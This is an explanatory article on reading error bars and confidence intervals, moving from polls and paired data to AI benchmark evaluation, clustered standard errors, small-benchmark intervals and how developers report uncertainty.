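Belia and colleagues concluded from 473 responses that many leading researchers had severe misconceptions about how error bars relate to statistical significance. Respondents did not adequately distinguish confidence intervals from standard-error bars. They also did not appreciate that it matters whether two means being compared come from separate groups or from the same people measured twice. The respondents were volunteers, so they may not represent all published researchers.

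The right answer for separate groups depends on the standard error of the difference. When two estimates are independent, their variances (squared standard errors) add, so

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

If two independent estimates have the same standard error, s, the standard error of their difference is √2 × s, or about 1.41s. The difference is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 times this amount, or about 2.77s.

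Suppose two independent estimates have the same standard error, s, and their 95% bars just touch. Each bar extends 1.96s from its estimate, so the estimates are 3.92s apart. The standard error of the difference is 1.41s, so the difference is 2.77 standard errors from zero (z = 2.77). If there were no true difference, a gap at least this large would occur only about 0.6% of the time (p = 0.006). Requiring that the bars not overlap is therefore a much stricter test than p < 0.05. It is stricter because it adds the two margins of error together, even though independent errors seldom reach their limits in opposite directions at the same time.

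Standard-error bars mislead in the other direction. When they just touch, the estimates are only 2s apart, which gives z = 1.41 and p = 0.16. A reader who took every gap between the bars as a real difference would be wrong in about one in six comparisons where no difference exists.

| Position of the bars | Distance between estimates | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-error bars just touch | 2s | 1.41 | 0.16 |
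| Standard-error bars have a gap of one standard error | 3s | 2.12 | 0.03 |
| 95% bars overlap by half a margin of error | 2.94s | 2.08 | 0.04 |
| 95% bars just touch | 3.92s | 2.77 | 0.006 |

The two middle rows correspond to rules of thumb that *Inference by Eye* (Cumming and Finch, 2005) proposed for reading graphs. A difference is significant at the 5% level if 95% bars overlap by no more than about half the average margin of error, or if the gap between standard-error bars is at least about one standard error. The rules work when each group has at least ten members and neither bar is more than twice as long as the other. Cumming and Finch cite a report that many medical researchers wrongly treat the point where 95% bars stop overlapping as the 5% threshold.

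Suppose one poll of 1,000 voters puts approval at 50% and a later, independent poll of 1,000 puts it at 55%. The standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, so z = 2.24 and p = 0.025. Many readers would nevertheless conclude that nothing had changed, because the 95% intervals, 46.9% to 53.1% and 51.9% to 58.1%, overlap by more than a point. If the later poll had found 54%, p would have been 0.07, even though the standard-error bars, 48.4% to 51.6% and 52.4% to 55.6%, would have been clearly separate.

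None of these rules apply when the same people are measured twice. If people who score high before a treatment also tend to score high afterwards, much of the variation between people cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose two means each have a margin of error of 10 points. The difference between them would have a margin of 14 points if the samples were independent, but 5.5 if the two sets of scores were paired and had a correlation of 0.85. The bars on the separate means don't show which case applies. According to Cumming and Finch, a large majority of the researchers whom Belia and colleagues tested overlooked the statement that the data were paired and read the bars as if the means were independent.

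### New names and better graphs

Several statisticians have blamed the word "confidence" for some of the confusion. In 2019 Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane proposed the name "compatibility interval", because the values inside are those most compatible with the data if the statistical model is correct. In a debate with Greenland in a medical journal the same year, Gelman preferred "uncertainty interval", because a wider interval means more uncertainty, while the current name seems to imply more confidence. Greenland objected that the interval doesn't include all the uncertainty.

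Election polls support Greenland's objection, since their actual errors are about twice what the stated margins imply. "Compatibility" is a weaker claim than "confidence", and it fits the link between intervals and significance tests. But the word alone may not explain much. In the Madrid survey, even master's students were not noticeably more likely to agree that the data were "compatible" with a mean between 0.1 and 0.4 than to agree with the supposedly false statements.

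There is better evidence that showing an interval helps readers avoid one mistake, which is taking a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Fidler gave ecology students a result from a small study that had found a sizeable effect but had not reached statistical significance. Of 55 students who saw it as a significance test, 24 (44%) made the mistake. When students saw a confidence interval, 10 of 55 (18%) did. An interval shows which large effects the data do not rule out, whereas "not significant" is easy to read as "zero".

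Graphs of averages can also make groups look more different than their members are. Suppose two groups of 400 people have average test scores of 100 and 103, each with a standard deviation of 15. The 95% confidence intervals just fail to overlap, and the difference in averages is highly significant. But a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other only about 56% of the time. *Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty* (2020) contrasts confidence intervals with 95% prediction intervals, which show the spread of individual outcomes by extending 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean. In this example, the prediction intervals would run from about 71 to 129 and from 74 to 132, making it obvious that the groups overlap heavily.

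For comparisons between averages, Cumming and Finch recommend plotting the difference with its own confidence interval. For the polls at 50% and 55%, that would be a single point at 5, with a bar from 0.6 to 9.4. The reader can see that the bar excludes zero without judging any overlap, and that the rise in approval might be tiny or substantial.

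## How should error bars be computed for AI benchmark results?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score AI models, and its scores contain sampling error, much as poll results do. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can tell strong AI safety research proposals from weaker ones. They showed 19 models 92 pairs of proposals, and an experienced researcher had preferred one proposal in each pair. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human experts.

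The formula used for the poll gives Fable 5 a standard error of 5.1 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 70%. On their main graph, Baig and colleagues shaded the range in which 95% of guessers would score, about 40% to 60% for 92 pairs, rather than drawing an interval for each model. They described Fable 5 as narrowly above chance. Its score is weak evidence that it did better than guessing, because they tested 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the chance of at least one scoring above the shaded range would have been more than one in three.

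The formula also treats the 92 pairs as independent, but they contain only 50 different proposals. Some proposals appear in ten pairs, so a model that misjudges one proposal can get many pairs wrong. In one version of the test, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did surprisingly well, but its accuracy dropped noticeably without the pairs that contained the most common proposals. An interval for Fable 5 that accounted for this overlap would therefore probably be wider than 50% to 70%, though Baig and colleagues' conclusion that the model falls short of the experts looks safer than the claim that it beats guessing.

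### What the questions are a sample of

A pollster samples from real voters, but a benchmark's questions usually aren't drawn from a larger list. Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treating them as a random draw from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of similar questions. The parameter being estimated is then the model's average score over that super-population.

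This assumption allows the use of sampling theory. It also fits what most people want from a benchmark, which is to learn how well a model would answer questions beyond those in the test. For a user who cared only about the 92 pairs in *TASTE*, the error bars would need to reflect how a model's answers vary from run to run, but not the choice of pairs.

Nobody drew the questions at random, which limits what the error bars cover. In *TASTE*, an AI model wrote the proposals, and Baig and colleagues kept only pairs for which one researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. An interval for Fable 5 therefore applies at best to other pairs made and filtered in the same way, not to the proposals a safety team would have to choose between in practice.

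Miller makes five recommendations:

1. Calculate a standard error from the spread of scores across questions.
2. Use a clustered standard error when questions come in related groups.
3. Reduce the noise in a model's answers, by asking repeatedly or by using the model's own probabilities.
4. Compare two models question by question.
5. Work out in advance whether the benchmark has enough questions to detect the difference of interest.

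The first is the formula from the poll, except that if answers can earn partial credit, the researcher should use the actual standard deviation of the scores instead of the shortcut for yes-or-no data. Miller notes that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the shortcut throughout, which made some of its intervals too wide.

### Related questions

Suppose a reading test has ten passages with ten questions each. A model gets every question right on six passages and every question wrong on the other four, so it scores 60%. Treating the 100 answers as independent gives a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. But the answers within each passage are all right or all wrong, so the test provides only ten independent observations, and the standard error should be 15.5 points.

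A clustered standard error handles this case and the less extreme ones. For each group of related questions (a cluster), the researcher adds up how far the scores lie above or below the overall average, and then squares the total:

clustered SE = (1/n) × √(sum of the squared cluster totals),

where n is the number of questions. In the example, six clusters have a total of +4 and four have a total of −6. The squares add up to 240, and √240/100 is 15.5 points. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, the deviations tend to cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

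Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models on three public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

On DROP the correction triples the error bar, so its 9,622 questions are worth only about 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H it hardly matters.

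Clustered standard errors need a fair number of clusters to work. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that creates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. The standard deviation of a small model's score across draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Ordinary 95% intervals were about the same width in both cases, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

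Resampling whole templates, which is similar to using a clustered standard error, raised coverage only to 85%. For 40 tasks from two software projects in a coding benchmark, the same approach gave 53% coverage. With a single project, coverage was zero because one cluster contains no information about how clusters differ.

Qiu proposes getting that information from earlier results. The researcher multiplies the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), where V is the number of problems from each source and ρ is the correlation between scores on problems from the same source. For GSM-Symbolic, ρ was estimated at 0.74 in a pilot study, which gave a multiplier of 2.8 for ten variants per template. The wider intervals had coverage of 93% to 98% when each attempt counted separately, but did worse when a model got credit for solving a problem in any of 16 attempts.

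### Noise in the answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Miller separates this noise from the effect of which questions are in the benchmark:

variance of the average score = (variance between questions + average variance of answers to the same question) / n.

If a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6. Asking every question twice and averaging the answers halves the answer variance, which reduces the total variance by a third. Asking four times reduces the total by half. Repeats can't remove more than two-thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Repeats don't count as extra questions, so the researcher should average them for each question before calculating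 the standard error.

When a model answers a multiple-choice question immediately, the researcher can use the probability it assigns to the correct option as the score, which removes the noise from sampling an answer. This doesn't work when the model writes out its reasoning first.

Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. At zero the model always gives its most probable answer, so the noise disappears. But on true-or-false questions, a 60% chance of being right becomes 100% and a 40% chance becomes 0%. In the example above, this raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. A single answer at normal temperature also has a total variance of 1/4, so the total hasn't fallen, and the researcher can no longer reduce it by asking each question again.

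Setting the temperature to zero can also shift the score. If the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly across questions from one-third to 1, the average score is 67% at normal temperature and 75% at zero. A researcher who wants to know how the model performs at zero should still test it there.

### Comparing two models

Miller illustrates the remaining advice with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. On MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 mathematics problems, Galleon scores 65.5% and Dreadnought 63.0%. The difference is 2.5 points, with a margin of error of 1.9 points if we treat the scores as independent, as we would the results of two separate polls.

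Both models answered the same questions, however, and they tend to find the same ones hard. The researcher can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and calculate the standard error of these paired differences. The same result follows from

SE of the paired difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. Miller sets r at 0.5 for MATH, which reduces the margin to ± 1.3 without a single extra question.

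MGSM repeats each problem in several languages, so the translations of one problem form a cluster. Dreadnought scores 78.0% on it, against 75.3% for the other model. Accounting for the clusters raises the models' standard errors from about 0.9 and 0.8 points to 1.6 and 1.5. Pairing the models' scores by question, with a correlation of 0.37, recovers only part of the lost precision. The interval for the difference then includes zero, although the simple interval, which ignores clustering, excludes it.

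| Galleon minus Dreadnought | Difference | Simple 95% interval | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (paired) | +2.5 | +0.6 to +4.4 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| MGSM (paired and clustered) | −2.7 | −5.0 to −0.4 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Readers can't make these corrections from two published scores alone, because they also need the correlation or the results for each question. Miller therefore asks developers to publish the paired differences, with their standard errors and correlations, whenever they compare models.

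The same quantities show how large a benchmark must be. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. To detect a true gap of 3 points 80% of the time, with a 5% significance test, Miller calculates

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (1/9) / 0.03² ≈ 969 questions.

The 1/9 is the variance of the paired differences. Miller derives it from two models with evenly spread scores and a correlation of 0.5, but that correlation gives 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 727 questions. A more important assumption is that the answers contain no random noise. If each model gives one right-or-wrong answer per question, the requirement rises to 3,600–3,900 questions. Miller's suggested minimum of 1,000 questions for new benchmarks is reasonable, but many comparisons need more.

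*TASTE* is far below that size. Even if its 92 pairs were independent, a model would need a true accuracy of about 64% to have an 80% chance of scoring detectably above guessing. Large leaderboards have the same problem because neighbouring models often have very close scores. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined two large leaderboards and found many gaps between neighbours too small for the benchmark to resolve.

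### Small benchmarks

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which needs a large number of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many newer benchmarks are too small for it. These benchmarks often have only tens or hundreds of questions, because difficult questions must be written and checked by experts, which is expensive.

Suppose a model answers 9 of 10 questions correctly. The simple interval runs from 71% to 109%, although no model can score above 100%. If the model answers all ten correctly, the interval has no width, as it did when none of 20 people approved.

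The simple method goes wrong by calculating the standard error as if the true accuracy were exactly the observed 90%. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this. It keeps every possible accuracy p for which

|observed score − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If the true accuracy were 60%, for example, the standard error would be 15.5 points and the observed score of 90% would be 1.94 standard errors away, so the interval includes 60%. If the true accuracy were 99%, the standard error would be only 3.1 points and the observed score would be too far below 99%, so the interval excludes it. The interval runs from 60% to 98%, almost the same as the Bayesian interval for nine successes in ten. For ten correct answers out of ten, it runs from 72% to 100%.

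Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies to measure how often the simple method fails. They drew accuracies evenly from 0% to 100% and generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it at close to their stated rates, even on small benchmarks.

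The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all accuracies, and the simple method does worst when the true accuracy is near 0% or 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 98% will answer all 100 questions correctly about 13% of the time, and the simple interval will then contain only 100%, missing the true value. This is why Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a number of questions above which the method becomes safe.

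In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only their Bayesian methods had the right coverage for clustered questions and paired comparisons on small benchmarks. The simulations favoured those methods somewhat, because the true accuracies came from the same distribution that the Bayesian analysis used as its prior. When the researchers changed the distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the simple ones.

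For one model on unrelated questions, there is little reason not to use the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate. In *TASTE*, it gives Fable 5 a range of 50% to 69%, nearly the same as before, because the score is near the middle of the scale. It also doesn't account for the shared proposals, which are the bigger problem.

### What developers publish

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, asks authors to complete a checklist about their papers. The checklist, reproduced in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), tells them to explain what variation an error bar captures, how they calculated the bar and whether it shows a standard deviation or a standard error. Authors may draw bars of one standard error if they label them. They should avoid symmetric bars that reach impossible values, such as the interval that extends to 109%.

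Some researchers doubt that such rules help. In *Standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) called them arbitrary requirements for getting a paper approved and complained that nobody had explained whether they improve research. A commenter on the blog post *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025) answered similar scepticism by asking what else would tone down the hype. Miller's MGSM example is a better answer to Recht, because the correct interval there changes which model to choose.

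In the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, the computer scientist Ian Arawjo (2026) surveyed some companies' reports. Arawjo found that when developers show error bars at all, they nearly always use one standard error either side. Google DeepMind did so for a mathematics system. The research group Epoch AI also plots standard errors, but labels them in only two views of its data. Scale AI's leaderboard has a "±" labelled only as a "range". METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, was the only exception Arawjo found. It uses clearly labelled 95% intervals.

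Anthropic described some of its error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. If Anthropic resampled the answers to each problem but not the problems themselves, the bars leave out the variation between problems, which Miller's method includes. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.1 described an accuracy score slightly below an earlier model's as "within error bars". That caution is useful, but readers would learn more from a paired difference with its own interval.

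Arawjo wants developers to draw 95% intervals because many viewers treat a bar of one standard error as nearly certain. Checking whether 95% bars overlap is too strict a test, as the polls showed, but Arawjo accepts the extra caution because benchmarks are imperfect measures. Miller recommends printing the standard error in brackets under each score. The two suggestions work well together because readers need the standard error for further calculations but are likely to misjudge it when it is drawn as a bar on a graph.

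### Errors that the bar leaves out

All these methods assume that the benchmark measures what it should. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60%, but it has memorised the answers to 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions because they leaked into its training data. It will score about 64%, with a 95% interval from 61% to 67% that excludes its true accuracy. Grading errors also bias the score. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly will score 95%. As with biased polls, adding more questions of the same kind doesn't remove the bias.

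Benchmark scores also depend on the test setup. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that rewording the prompt, changing the temperature or using a different AI model as the judge can shift scores enough to reverse rankings. Standard intervals ignore this variation, and their coverage gets worse as the benchmark grows. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found typical standard errors to be 40% to 60% too small, so the correct ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. Researchers can measure part of this variation by repeating the test with several prompts and judges, then include it in the error bar.

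*TASTE* shows how much one such choice can matter. In the main results, Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when the models were asked to predict the researchers' preferences. When the models were asked for their own preferences, it scored 62%, above Fable 5's 60%. Some of that change may be chance, but the two versions rank the models differently. A reader's comment on *TASTE* also objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and the models couldn't search the web, so neither group could form a considered opinion.

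Even deciding which answers belong to a model can be difficult. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's safeguards blocked some test prompts before they reached Fable 5. In some applications, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Testers who used the API got a refusal, which they could count as a failure, or they could let Opus 4.8 try the question. Baig and colleagues filled the gaps left by Fable 5's refusals with its answers from other runs where possible, and with Opus 4.8's answers as a last resort.
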